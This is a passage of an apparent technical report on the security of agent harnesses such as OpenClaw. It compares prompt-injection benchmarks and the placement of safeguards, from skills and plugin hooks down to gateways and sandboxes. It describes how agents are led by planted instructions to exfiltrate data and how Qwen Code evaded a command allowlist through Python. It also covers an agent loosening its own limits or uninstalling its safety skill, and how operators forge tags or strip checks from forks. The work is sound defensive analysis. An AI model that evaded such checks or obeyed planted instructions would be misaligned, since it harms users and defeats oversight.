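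Wang and colleagues also state that an agent is much riskier than its model alone. This is plausible, since a model without tools can't delete anything, but they report no scores for the models alone, so they don't show how large the difference is.

### How much safety the harness adds

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the harness and the model separately in *ClawSafety*. They built 120 scenarios set in simulated workplaces, such as a law office and a finance department. In each, an ordinary user works with the agent for up to 64 conversation turns, during which the agent encounters an instruction planted in a skill file, an email or a web page. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful action, such as putting a secret into a draft email.

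On OpenClaw, attacks succeeded 40% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of the time against GPT-5.1, with three other models in between. Wei and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.6 on two other harnesses. Attacks succeeded 45.8% of the time on NemoClaw, Nvidia's sandboxed version of OpenClaw, and 48.6% of the time on Nanobot, a lightweight alternative. Changing the harness shifted the success rate by up to 8.6 percentage points, while changing the model shifted it by up to 35.

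The smaller figure, a gap of 8.6 points, could be due to chance, since with this many scenarios the standard error of the difference is about seven points if the scenarios count as independent. The three harnesses may also not have faced the same set. The full set has 40 scenarios for each type of attack, but several of the percentages by type for NemoClaw and Nanobot correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 24, not out of 40. The differences by type of attack are larger. Planted emails succeeded 45% of the time on OpenClaw and 62.5% on Nanobot, while planted skill files succeeded slightly less often on Nanobot. These differences at least cast doubt on Verdent's assumption, made about the altered Claude Code, that a model behaves the same whatever client surrounds it.

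NemoClaw adds controls on network traffic and isolates the agent's files, yet attacks were no less successful against it. This is probably because many of them succeed by planting a false figure or a secret in a document that the agent is supposed to write, and the sandbox allows the agent to write that document.

The nearest thing to a test with and without protection comes from Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. They ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a smaller derivative of OpenClaw with added defences, using the same five models on each. On average attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on OpenClaw, 51.7% on NemoClaw and 34.9% on SeClaw. The average for SeClaw conceals enormous differences between models:

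| Model | Attack success on OpenClaw | Attack success on SeClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.9% |

Going back from SeClaw to OpenClaw would leave an operator using GPT-5.4 with much less protection against attacks. With Opus 4.6, the total number of successful attacks would hardly change, but the mix of attacks would. For Opus and both Gemini models, SeClaw sharply reduced successful attacks through malicious skills and plugins, while the other three kinds of attack in the test succeeded more often. Niu and colleagues attribute some of this increase to SeClaw's more structured tool calls. For example, a model that used to leave a password out of its free text may now put it in the message-body field of a notification tool.

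Much of SeClaw's advantage also comes from missing features. Malicious plugins hidden inside skills succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whatever the model, because their code runs in the gateway without going through the model. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which doesn't load such plugins, but its users lose a way of extending the agent. Some of the defences meant to catch attacks as they happened did little. Together, SeClaw's memory checks and its ability to restore earlier states lowered the success rate of the attacks they targeted by about one percentage point.

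So the harness can add a lot of safety to a model that is easy to fool, and very little to one that already resists most attacks. It is harder to say what an operator would lose by stripping a particular agent, because neither Wei and colleagues nor Niu and colleagues compare a codebase with a copy that lacks only one safeguard. Their harnesses differ in features, prompts and tools as well as in protection, as do OpenClaw and KimiClaw. A proper test would keep the version, the model and the tasks fixed and remove the checks one at a time.

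It would also need to treat the operator as the attacker, since someone who strips a fork to misuse it gives the harmful instructions themselves. In both studies, the user is honest and someone else plants the harmful instruction, so the results show how well the harness protects its operator. The tests by Wang and colleagues come closer to testing a malicious operator, since many of them consist of plainly risky commands, but they also leave each harness as its developers shipped it.

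### Forks that add protection

People can also alter an agent to make it stricter. SeClaw is one example, and enclawed, a fork of OpenClaw for banks, hospitals, defence contractors and similar organisations, goes further. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a version that blocks outside connections unless the organisation has allowed them, loads only plugins with an approved digital signature, scans output for sensitive data and keeps a log designed so that later changes can be detected. It also lets a person pause or stop an agent while it works.

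Metere rejects the easier solution of changing OpenClaw's settings. OpenClaw came with 78 modules that such an organisation would have to forbid, mostly connections to chat services and model providers, and an upgrade or a careless installation could turn one back on. Deleting them from the code makes this much harder to do by accident. A logging plugin would not be enough either, because it would load through the same unverified route as any other plugin. The check has to run in the host program before any plugin code does. Metere also argues that OpenClaw could not adopt these restrictions and remain the open, connected assistant that its users want. However, the OpenClaw Foundation has since begun a separate edition for companies, with central control and auditing, which meets some of the same needs.

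These arguments work well against accidents and careless staff, but have less force against an operator who objects to the checks. The operator of enclawed chooses at startup between a strict mode and an open mode that only issues warnings, and the choice is fixed until the next restart. An operator could also edit the code, as Metere edited OpenClaw's.

The evidence that enclawed works is also limited. All 204 of its tests pass, including 58 simulated attacks such as forged signatures and attempts to get data past the filters, but the results come from Metere, who wrote the program. The tests check whether each part works as intended, not how often attacks succeed against a real model running inside enclawed, which Niu and colleagues measured for SeClaw.

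A protective fork also needs as much upkeep as any other. By June 2026, researchers had disclosed more than 130 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw that year, according to Niu and colleagues. If nobody merges the fixes into a hardened fork, it can end up with more known vulnerabilities than the original despite its stricter rules.

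## Where a safety hook can sit and whom it stops there

The second premise of the fork-and-strip argument is that the safeguard runs on a machine the operator controls. Developers can still put a check in different places on that machine, from a sentence in the prompt to the operating system's kernel, which controls access to files, memory and devices. Its location makes a large difference against some threats and none against others.

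Four threats matter here. An outsider may manipulate the agent by planting instructions that its model follows. A plugin may be malicious. A careless operator may misconfigure a check they want, or approve actions without reading them. Or an operator may be hostile and want the check gone.

### The reference monitor

The usual standard for such checks comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Someone with a valid account might write a program to reach data above their clearance, so Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of what each user may do.

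A reference monitor must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Security engineers now call running every time "complete mediation". This principle requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) take it from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder.

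Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitor. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check didn't run every time. The operating system was far too big to verify as a monitor itself, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

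An agent harness that puts its checks in plugins does badly for similar reasons. A plugin runs in the same process as the core and the other plugins, any of which could alter it. Anyone verifying the check would also have to verify everything else in that process, and a modern harness such as Claude Code can be larger than the Honeywell system.

Anderson's standard also presupposes that the system can identify each user and that someone physically protects the machine, which limits how well it applies to forks. A fork's hostile operator owns the computer, unlike the malicious user in Anderson's study, who has an account on a computer that belongs to the Air Force.

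### Fixed hooks in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel has hooks that come much closer to this standard. Around the turn of the century, several groups had built stronger access controls for Linux, but *Linux Security Module Framework*, by Wright, Cowan and colleagues, reports little consensus on which was best. Building one of them into the kernel would have imposed it on everyone. The Linux Security Modules framework instead put the hooks in the kernel and left the rules to replaceable modules. According to the kernel documentation's *Linux Security Modules*, WireX started the project, several security projects developed it jointly, and it entered the mainstream kernel in December 2003.

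To open a file, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel finds the file and applies its ordinary permission rules. If these allow the access, the kernel calls the hook, and the active module applies its own policy. If the module returns an error, the kernel refuses the request. Two well-known modules, SELinux and AppArmor, use these hooks to apply very different kinds of policy.

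Ordinary programs cannot bypass the kernel hook, because the processor lets them reach the disk only through the kernel. A hook inside an agent harness has no comparable protection, so any code in the harness's process can make its own system calls without calling the function that runs tools.

The division between fixed hooks and replaceable policy would suit agents well. The harness's developers could guarantee that a check runs before every action, and each organisation could supply its own rules. A company that wanted a stricter deletion check could then supply one without editing the code that calls it.

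However, Linux is also open source. A machine's administrator can start it with a security module switched off or compile a kernel without the module. The module's hooks therefore restrain programs and ordinary users only if the administrator keeps the module in place.

### Instructions and skills

The easiest place to put a check in an agent is the text the model reads. The check can be a rule in the prompt or a skill, which is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent can use when it seems relevant. Either works only if the model follows it.

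SecureMaxx, a prototype from a hackathon on biological risk, gives an agent a skill for screening DNA sequences. Its instructions direct the model to use the screening tool when sequences appear, but set no fixed trigger. In a simple test with ten harmless and ten hazardous sequences, the model never refused to help without the skill. With the skill, it refused in 70% of the hazardous cases, and its answers on the harmless ones didn't change.

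Screening was less reliable when it was incidental to the agent's task. The developers asked an agent to write a description of a software project that happened to contain DNA files, and varied how many files it had to read before it reached the hazardous one. The agent screened the sequences when it had only a few files to read first, but not when it had ten or fifty. The developers also expect that an agent set on a harmful task would avoid a tool it knew would lead to a refusal.

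*Building openclaw-shield* describes a similar weakness, which Goldberg found in early 2026 while building a protective OpenClaw plugin for the security company Knostic. One part of the plugin inserted a security policy into the agent's context on every turn. When a user directly asked for a deletion, the agent read the policy and deleted the file anyway. Goldberg got better results from a gate tool that the agent was supposed to call before running any command, and that replied whether the action was allowed. In the reported tests, the agent called the tool, was denied and told the user. But the call was still left to the model, and Goldberg concedes that a sufficiently adversarial prompt could make it skip the gate.

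A skill may therefore stop a manipulated agent or catch a careless operator's mistake, but it guarantees neither. It has no effect on a malicious plugin, whose code runs without going through the model. A hostile operator can delete the skill, and an outsider might be able to get it removed too. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single malicious instruction could make an agent uninstall its own safety skill.

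### Plugin hooks

A function on a plugin hook doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The Open Agent Passport, which Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, presents as an open specification, is a well-documented example. The passport is a digitally signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits, such as which websites it may fetch from or how much it may pay in one transaction. Before each tool call, the hook computes

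$$\text{authorize}(T, P, \Pi) \rightarrow (D, L),$$

where $T$ is the tool call, $P$ the passport, $\Pi$ the policy rules, $D$ the decision and $L$ a signed log entry.

The function first checks that the passport is active and lists the capability that the call needs. It then looks up the policy for that capability and compares the call's details with each rule. If the passport is invalid, the policy is missing or the call breaks a rule, the function denies the call. The process uses no language model, so the same inputs always give the same decision. The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the vendor's servers, excluding network time, and 174 milliseconds on a local machine.

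Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, with high limits and no restriction on recipients, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. Under the strictest policy, where the prize was $5,000, all 879 attempts failed.

The contest shows convincingly that manipulating the model gains an attacker nothing if the hook refuses the call. It is much weaker evidence of how well a realistic policy would separate good payments from bad ones, because the strictest passport granted no capabilities and had a spending limit of zero, so it would have blocked a legitimate transfer too. The contest covered only banking, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system. Version 1.0 checks each call separately, so an attacker could split a forbidden payment into several permitted ones.

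All of this assumes that the harness calls the hook. Goldberg found that OpenClaw's developers had defined 14 hooks, but version 2026.1.30 called only three. The hook before tool calls was not one of them, so a plugin could register a blocking function there and the harness would never run it. The code to call it existed only in the development code for version 2026.2.1, and Goldberg spent a lot of time looking for the fault before noticing that the installed program and the source code were different versions.

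OpenClaw has evidently connected the tool-call hook since then. Uchibeke reported by March 2026 that an integration using the hook was in production, and OpenClaw's documentation now covers it. But a particular release may not call every documented hook. An operator can check by having the agent attempt a harmless action that the plugin forbids, ideally repeating the test after updates. Goldberg had already needed to update Knostic's plugin several times to keep up with OpenClaw.

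A working plugin hook stops a manipulated agent if the rules cover the action. It also protects a careless operator who has installed the plugin and left it on. A malicious plugin in the same process could interfere with the hook. The hook can't stop a hostile operator because, as Uchibeke acknowledges, anyone who controls the runtime can bypass it. Moving the decision to the vendor's servers wouldn't change this, because the harness would still run on the operator's machine, and the operator could modify it to ignore refusals.

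### Hooks in the platform core

Developers can instead write the check into the harness's own code, as a platform-level hook. In invented and simplified code, the function that runs tools might then look like this:

```
function run_tool(action):
    if core_check(action) == BLOCK:
        return "refused"
    for check in registry["before_action"]:
        if check(action) == BLOCK:
            return "refused"
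    return execute(action)
```

The core check runs even if the registry is empty. Operators don't have to find it, install it or keep it compatible with new releases, and it is in place before any plugin loads.

Many safeguards are off by default. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for ten kinds of security mechanism, such as read-only modes, limits on network access and lists of permitted commands, in 40 coding harnesses. They confirmed 205 cases of a harness having one of these mechanisms. In 109 cases the user had to switch it on, in 64 it was on by default but the user could switch it off, and in only 32 was there no off switch.

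They then tested six harnesses, all using the model GLM-5.2, on 23 programming tasks with attacks hidden in the project files and services. On average, attacks succeeded 95.6% of the time with automatic approval on, meaning the harness ran actions without asking, and 29.2% with it off. Results varied widely by harness. With approvals required, Qwen Code stopped every attack but passed only 50.0% of the checks on the legitimate work, down from 94.6%, while attacks on Codex CLI still succeeded 81.7% of the time.

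The reviewer in these tests was a second language model, which doesn't get bored as human reviewers do. OpenClaw's security roadmap describes how approval prompts arrive faster than people can read them, until users turn on automatic approval to get their work done. The developers want to show fewer, more informative prompts. They are experimenting with approvals that take account of what the user asked for, and the approval code now checks inside common shell wrappers, so that a forbidden deletion command doesn't get through because it is inside another command.

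Complete mediation requires a check to look inside wrappers, and putting the check in the core doesn't automatically make it do so. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a list of permitted commands reduced the attack success rate from 98.1% to 50.0%. In one trial, Qwen Code correctly rejected a malicious checking program, but then ran the same program through the Python interpreter, which was on the list. It got full marks on its legitimate task, and the attack succeeded completely.

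A list of forbidden commands did better in the same benchmark, cutting the attack success rate from 41.7% to 1.3% across four harnesses. But the benchmark used the same attacks with and without the list, so none were disguised to get past it. When Hegelich and colleagues tested simple text patterns against attacks that included disguised commands, the patterns blocked only 44% of the attacks.

A core check also offers limited protection against malicious plugins. It applies when a plugin asks the harness to run a tool, but a native plugin can act directly or change the core's functions in memory. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to existing governance products for agents, which typically run in the same process as the agent they govern. OpenClaw's main defence is to refuse to install releases that ClawHub, its plugin collection, has marked as malicious and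 quarantined. Plugins from other sources don't pass through ClawHub.

### One command in three agents

Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to upload the user's password file. The model follows the instruction and produces a tool call with a shell command to upload the file. Whether the command runs depends on where the check is and whether anyone has changed the agent.

In the stock agent, a protective plugin detects the file or the unfamiliar address and blocks the call. The model receives a refusal and the file stays where it is. If the operator has removed the plugin, the loop over the registry has nothing to run, so the harness executes the command. A core check would still block it. In a stripped fork, the programmer has also removed the core check, so `run_tool` just executes the action.

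| Agent | If the check is in a plugin | If the check is in the core |
|---|---|---|
| Stock agent | Refuses the upload | Refuses the upload |
| Plugin removed | Uploads the file | Refuses the upload |
| Stripped fork | Uploads the file | Uploads the file |

Moving the hook into the core changes only the middle row. That is still an improvement, because forgotten, broken and disabled plugins are probably far more common than stripped forks. It also makes a stripped fork more work to maintain. But a fork copies the core along with the plugins, so its maintainer can still remove the hook. In a stripped fork, only something outside the harness can protect the password file.

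### Watchers and gateways

An agent's plugins and ordinary tool calls can't reach a check that runs in a separate process. ClawKeeper uses a second OpenClaw installation, called the watcher, only to supervise the first. Plugins in the working agent send the watcher the conversation, the tool calls and other details as they happen. If the watcher detects signs of danger, it signals the working agent to pause and ask the user for confirmation. The watcher can run on the same computer or on a remote server that supervises many agents.

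Liu and colleagues rate watchers as safer than plugins, and plugins as safer than skills, but these ratings are judgements, not measurements. They tested ClawKeeper with skills, plugins and the watcher combined, so the results don't show how much the watcher contributed. The test used 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories. ClawKeeper stopped 85% to 90% of the attacks in every category, while seven other protective tools stopped 45% to 70% in the categories they covered. ClawKeeper's narrowest lead was 15 percentage points, or three attacks out of 20.

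The watcher is also only partly independent of the working agent. An attacker who manipulates the working agent can't uninstall the watcher, but the watcher receives only what the plugins send, and it relies on the working agent to pause. If someone removes those plugins, the watcher keeps running but receives nothing.

A gateway is stronger because actions have to pass through it. Here the word means a separate program between the agent and the systems it acts on, not OpenClaw's main process, which is also called the gateway. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) designs one for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. Network rules let the agent contact little besides its model and the gateway. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials needed to change anything, so an agent that bypasses the gateway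 has no credentials for making changes.

The Kubernetes control server also has its own rules for agent accounts, such as forbidding them to delete running services. These rules apply even if an agent gets round the gateway with a stolen credential. Podala Narasimha makes the demanding assumption that an attacker completely controls the agent, but reports no measurements. The design also depends on whoever runs the Kubernetes system being trustworthy.

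OpenClaw's Proxyline partially applies this idea to network traffic. It sends the harness's ordinary connections through a proxy, a separate program that the operator chooses and that can refuse forbidden addresses. According to OpenClaw, some connections can still bypass the proxy, including those made by other programs the agent starts. To close these gaps, an operator would have to configure the machine or network to block all outgoing traffic that doesn't go through the proxy.

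A gateway can stop a manipulated agent or a malicious plugin from doing anything that needs the gateway's credentials. It also gives a careless operator a second line of defence, but an operator who owns the gateway can rewrite its rules or give the agent the credentials directly.

### Sandboxes and the kernel

The lowest level covers whatever the agent's programs do, whichever tool started them. A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses a process may use, and the operating system's kernel blocks everything else. Hegelich and colleagues argue that agent security belongs at this level because many serious failures happen below the tool call. For instance, a harness may approve a harmless-looking file path that is really a link to a protected file. They recommend checking files, processes and network connections when the agent's program opens them.

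Their own system applies this principle with fixed rules. In a first test, it blocked about 94% of attacks without refusing any harmless actions. A language model acting as judge blocked every attack but also refused 98.3% of the harmless actions. The 252 attacks and harmless actions were prepared test cases, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

Restrictions at this level can be very effective. In HarnessSecurity-Bench, cutting off network access reduced successful attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%. It also lowered the agents' pass rate on legitimate checks by 24.5 percentage points, mostly because some tasks needed the same network that the attacks used, for example to download a software package.

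Restrictions with the same name can differ in strength. Limiting which files the agent could change lowered attack success from 100% to zero on Codex CLI, but left it at 97.5% on Claude Code. Codex applies the limit through its sandbox, which may be why the agent couldn't get round it by starting another program. OpenClaw's fs-safe library helps programmers avoid writing outside a permitted folder by mistake, but OpenClaw stresses that it is not a sandbox. A plugin allowed to run shell commands can still use them to reach other files.

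A sandbox stops a malicious plugin only if the plugin runs inside it. Even then, the plugin can misuse whatever the sandbox allows the agent to reach. The kernel also has no information about the purpose of an action. Uchibeke gives the example of an agent with a limit of $100 per payment that tries to pay $500 through a permitted service. The sandbox lets the payment through because the network connection is allowed, while a hook that reads the amount can refuse it.

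AgentKernel combines both kinds of check. The agent can reach its model, its tools and its stored memory only through three controlled interfaces. Before a tool runs, a privileged program works out which files and addresses it should need and installs the list in the kernel, where it also applies to any further programs the tool starts. When several parties set permissions, the agent gets only those on which they all agree:

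$$S_{\text{eff}} = S_{\text{dev}} \cap S_{\text{ops}} \cap S_{\text{ctx}}.$$

Here $S_{\text{dev}}$ is what the developer permits, $S_{\text{ops}}$ what the operator permits, and $S_{\text{ctx}}$ what the current situation permits. If the developer allows an agent to read files and send email, and the operator allows it to send email and make payments, the agent can at most send email. A careless operator therefore can't give the agent more permissions than the developer allows.

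Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can plant instructions, supply malicious tools and poison the agent's memory, but can't bypass the three interfaces or change the checks in the kernel. Attacks that take over the host's kernel are out of scope. They add that mediation is incomplete if the agent keeps any other route to its tools or data, such as a spare credential. A hostile operator already has the powers that these assumptions deny to the attacker, and can reconnect the agent to its tools directly or run it on a machine without AgentKernel.

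### The levels compared

The table gives the position when every part runs on machines that the operator controls.

| Level | Manipulated agent | Malicious plugin | Careless operator | Hostile operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and skills | Sometimes stops it | Doesn't stop it | Sometimes helps | Doesn't stop them |
| Plugin hooks | Stops the calls its rules cover | Doesn't stop it reliably | Helps if installed and switched on | Doesn't stop them |
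| Platform core | Stops the calls its rules cover | Stops some tool calls, but not direct actions | Helps by default | Doesn't stop them |
| Separate watcher | Often stops it, if the agent's reports are complete | Doesn't stop it reliably | Helps while connected | Doesn't stop them |
| Separate gateway | Stops forbidden actions that need the gateway | Stops forbidden actions that need the gateway | Helps if its rules are sound | Doesn't stop them |
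| Sandbox and kernel | Stops access outside the sandbox | Stops access outside the sandbox, if the plugin runs inside | Helps if switched on and not too permissive | Doesn't stop them |

Lower levels generally protect more firmly against manipulated agents and malicious plugins, but less information is available there about what an action means. An operator who wants protection therefore has good reason to combine levels. The last column is the same in every row because the hostile operator administers every level. OpenClaw accepts this, and writes in its discussion of plugins that it "should not pretend users do not own their own machines".

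In a company, the person who wants to remove a check often isn't the operator. They may be an employee using an agent on a laptop that the IT department administers. If they can't change the sandbox, run unapproved programs or reach the company's systems except through its gateway, a stripped fork gains them very little on that laptop. This is close to the situation Anderson had in mind, a hostile user on somebody else's computer. But the same employee can install the fork on a computer at home, where they are the operator and the company's controls protect only the company's systems.

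## Making safeguards hard to remove

The third premise of the fork-and-strip argument is that an agent keeps working after an operator removes its safeguards. If it stops working, the operator gains little. Developers can weaken this premise by making a safeguard hard to remove or by making the agent depend on it.

Tamper resistance makes a safeguard hard to remove or alter, and tamper evidence lets someone detect that it has been removed or altered. A medicine bottle often has both, with a cap that small children can't open and a foil seal underneath. The foil tears easily, but a buyer who finds it torn knows that someone has opened the bottle.

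People easily confuse tamper evidence with tamper resistance in software because developers build both from the same parts. A program that compares a file with a stored fingerprint and reports any difference provides tamper evidence. If it also won't run when it finds a difference, it becomes tamper-resistant, but only against people who can't change the program.

### Hash checks

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A program can record the fingerprint of its safety settings file and recompute it later. If the two fingerprints differ, the file has changed.

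*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) applies this method to the configuration files that give coding agents their instructions and permissions. In 10,008 public GitHub repositories, about 10% of these files were exact duplicates of files in other repositories, even after adjusting for forks. Madatha's system, Rel(AI)Build, keeps a hash of every approved file, and its installer stops if a file doesn't match its hash. The installer caught all ten altered files in a test, though Madatha points out that this shows only that a hash check detects a changed hash.

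The installer also writes a list of what it has installed and adds a stamp to it:

$$t = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(m).$$

Here $m$ is the list, $k$ is a secret key, and HMAC is a standard way of hashing the two together. Nobody can compute the right stamp for a changed list without knowing $k$. But by default, Rel(AI)Build derives $k$ from the list's location on the user's machine. Madatha acknowledges that any process running under the same user account can read the key and forge a valid stamp. The default stamp therefore detects accidental changes, such as a badly merged edit, but not deliberate forgery.

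Rel(AI)Build's activity log is weaker still. Each line carries a hash of its own content, and the published checking procedure recomputes each hash separately, without a key. Someone who edits a line can therefore update its hash to match, and the procedure would not detect a deleted line. If each hash also covered the previous one, a missing line would break the chain, but whoever controls the log could rebuild it. Detecting this would require someone else to keep a copy of the latest hash.

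Hash checks still help careless operators and people who want to confirm that a download is genuine. They need to get the hash from the upstream project, because a dishonest distributor can supply an altered agent with a matching hash.

### Keys on the operator's machine

Suppose an HMAC tag protects a rules file that stops an agent from deleting anything outside a scratch folder. An operator who wants to remove that rule changes the file from $m$ to $m'$, reads the key $k$, computes a new tag $t' = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(m')$, and replaces the old tag with it. When the program next checks the file, the tag matches.

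A digital signature keeps the secret away from the operator. It uses a pair of keys: a private key that creates signatures and a public key that can only verify them. The upstream developers can keep the private key to themselves and ship the public one with the agent. An operator then has no way to forge the developers' signature on an altered plugin or policy, but doesn't need to. In simplified code, the part of the harness that checks signatures might look like this:

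```
function load_plugin(plugin):
    if verify(plugin, plugin.signature, trusted_key):
        run(plugin)
```

Everything in this function is on the operator's machine, so the operator can replace `trusted_key` with their own public key and sign the altered plugin, or remove the condition so that every plugin loads. Storing a key in a security chip would prevent the operator from copying it, but the operator could still edit the harness to skip the chip's check or ignore the result.

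Madatha suggests that organisations replace the machine-local key with a signing key of their own, although Rel(AI)Build doesn't yet support this. Such a key would stop an employee or a malicious program from forging a stamp on a computer that the IT department manages, but the IT department could still switch the check off. An operator can't switch off a check that runs on someone else's machine, which is the idea behind remote attestation.

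Plugin signatures are better at blocking malicious code than at preventing the removal of safeguards. An agent that loads only signed plugins, as Metere's enclawed does, is protected against a malicious author who has no approved key. But a rule about which plugins may load doesn't require any particular plugin to be present, so an agent with no plugins satisfies it. The developers could add a second rule that the agent must not start without its safety plugin, but the operator could remove that rule too, since it would also be a few lines of code in the operator's copy.

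### Settings the agent cannot change

An agent may also remove its own safeguards. *Safe and Ethical Open-Source Agent Architectures* (Di Maio, 2026) addresses this danger. It is a draft note, dated 11 March, for community groups of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. The draft is open for comment and isn't an official position of any of these groups.

Di Maio was reacting to autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It lets an agent edit its own training code, run experiments and keep the improvements, about a hundred times in one night. An OpenClaw agent working the same way could change its own limits while its owner slept. The owner might have asked for this optimisation without expecting the agent to find that looser limits improved its score. A planted instruction could also make the agent rewrite its standing orders, and the change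 would persist in later sessions.

The draft proposes storing the limits in a write-protected area that the agent's running code cannot reach, much as a device keeps its firmware separate from ordinary software. Any change would need the owner's confirmation through a channel that the agent cannot use or imitate. The system would log changes before they took effect, and an updated skill would need the same approval as a new one.

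The confirmation channel is probably the hardest part to get right. Many people talk to OpenClaw through Telegram and also give it access to their email. If the confirmation request arrived in either place, an agent with enough access could answer it. The owner would need a separate channel, such as a phone app the agent can't open or a physical button.

The draft doesn't specify how to protect the settings from being overwritten. On an ordinary computer, one way is to run the agent under a user account that doesn't own the settings file. OpenClaw's fixes of April 2026 already restrict which settings a model can change through the gateway, but a shell command that runs under the owner's account may be able to access the file directly.

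These measures, if implemented well, would stop a manipulated agent, an agent that loosens its own limits, and a malicious plugin confined to the agent's account. They wouldn't stop an owner who wants to remove the limits, because the design gives the owner the final decision.

### Safety logic in the core functions

Developers could also mix safety logic into the functions that do the agent's work, so that nobody can simply delete the safety part. For example, one function could work out where a file really is, decide whether the agent may touch it, and open it for the rest of the program:

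```
function open_for_agent(path):
    target = find_true_location(path)
    if not allowed(target):
        return REFUSED
    return open(target)
```

The agent needs this function to open files, but an operator can delete only the lines that refuse access, because the lines that open files don't depend on them. The agent would depend on the check only if the check supplied something the agent couldn't get elsewhere, as OpenClaw's gateway supplies its cloud workers with access to the model. Even then, an operator who owns the gateway could remove the check.

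Scattering such decisions across hundreds of functions would still slow removal. Someone would have to find each one, and later upstream changes would keep bringing some back.

Scattering the checks through the code would make everyday work harder for maintainers and auditors, whether or not anyone tried to strip the agent. Anderson's reference monitor had to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, but with scattered checks, an auditor would have to read most of the harness to learn what it forbids. A contributor who fixed a bug in the file-handling code might weaken a safety rule without realising it. A company that wanted a stricter deletion rule could no longer swap one module for another, as the Linux kernel's fixed hooks allow. Users would also find it harder to correct a check that blocked something harmless, and some might switch to a stripped fork as a result.

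This extra work may not deter attackers for long, because coding agents can now do much of it. In July, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) described how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, slightly more than the leaked source of Claude Code. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded that Bun could move to almost any language in a week or two.

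Sumner wanted the translated program to behave like the original, and could test whether it did. But someone stripping an agent wants to keep most of its behaviour and remove the rest, so they have to tell the two apart. This is easier with an open-source project, because its documentation and tests usually describe what the agent should refuse. Maintainers could also use coding agents, for instance to rearrange the checks in every release, but people running a fork don't have to adopt the new release.

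Scattered checks would therefore stop people who aren't willing to spend much effort, and that group is shrinking. They would also prevent accidental removal, but so would a single check in the core, which is much easier to audit.

### Obfuscation

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same things but is hard for people to understand, much as Anthropic did with Claude Code before the leak. An open-source project has less freedom to do this, because the Open Source Definition does not allow deliberately obfuscated source code.

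The best-known theoretical result on obfuscation comes from Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*. They asked whether a general method could turn any program into a "virtual black box", meaning that the scrambled text would reveal nothing that people couldn't learn by feeding the program inputs and watching the outputs. More exactly, for every efficient attacker $A$ there must be an efficient simulator $S$ such that

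$$\bigl|\Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{P}(1^{|P|}) = 1]\bigr|$$

is negligible. Here $O(P)$ is the scrambled version of program $P$, which $A$ can read in full. $S$ receives only the program's length, $|P|$, and can run $P$ on inputs of its choice.

They proved that no method can do this for every program. Their proof starts with two small programs that share two long secret numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Program $C$ outputs $\beta$ if its input is $\alpha$, and 0 otherwise. Program $D$ takes another program as its input and outputs 1 if that program turns $\alpha$ into $\beta$. Someone who can only try inputs will almost certainly never guess $\alpha$, and so can't distinguish $C$ from a program that always outputs 0. But anyone who has the text of both programs, however badly scrambled, can run $D$ on $C$ and see it output 1, which tells them something they couldn't have learned by trying inputs.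 The full proof combines the two into one program.

The theorem relies on specially constructed counterexamples, so other programs may still be possible to obfuscate, and ordinary obfuscation may still slow attackers down. The paper also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires only that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that behave identically. Cryptographers have since constructed methods that achieve this under standard assumptions, but these methods are far too slow for something like an agent harness.

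Even perfect obfuscation would be of limited use against an operator who forks an agent and strips out its safety layer. It could hide a signing key inside a local check, so that the operator couldn't extract the key and forge approvals. But approvals restrain the operator only if somebody else requires them, and an operator who doesn't need approval can write a new harness without understanding the old one. Obfuscation mainly stops people who want to modify a particular program but lack the skill or patience to get around it. It also makes the program harder for honest users to inspect.

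### Hardware that runs only approved code

Some phones and game consoles run only software that the manufacturer has approved. The chip contains a public key that nobody can change, and when the device starts, it uses this key to verify the first piece of software before running it. That software verifies the next piece, and so on. An owner can't replace the key by editing a file, so if the design has no flaws, it can stop even a hostile owner from running unapproved software.

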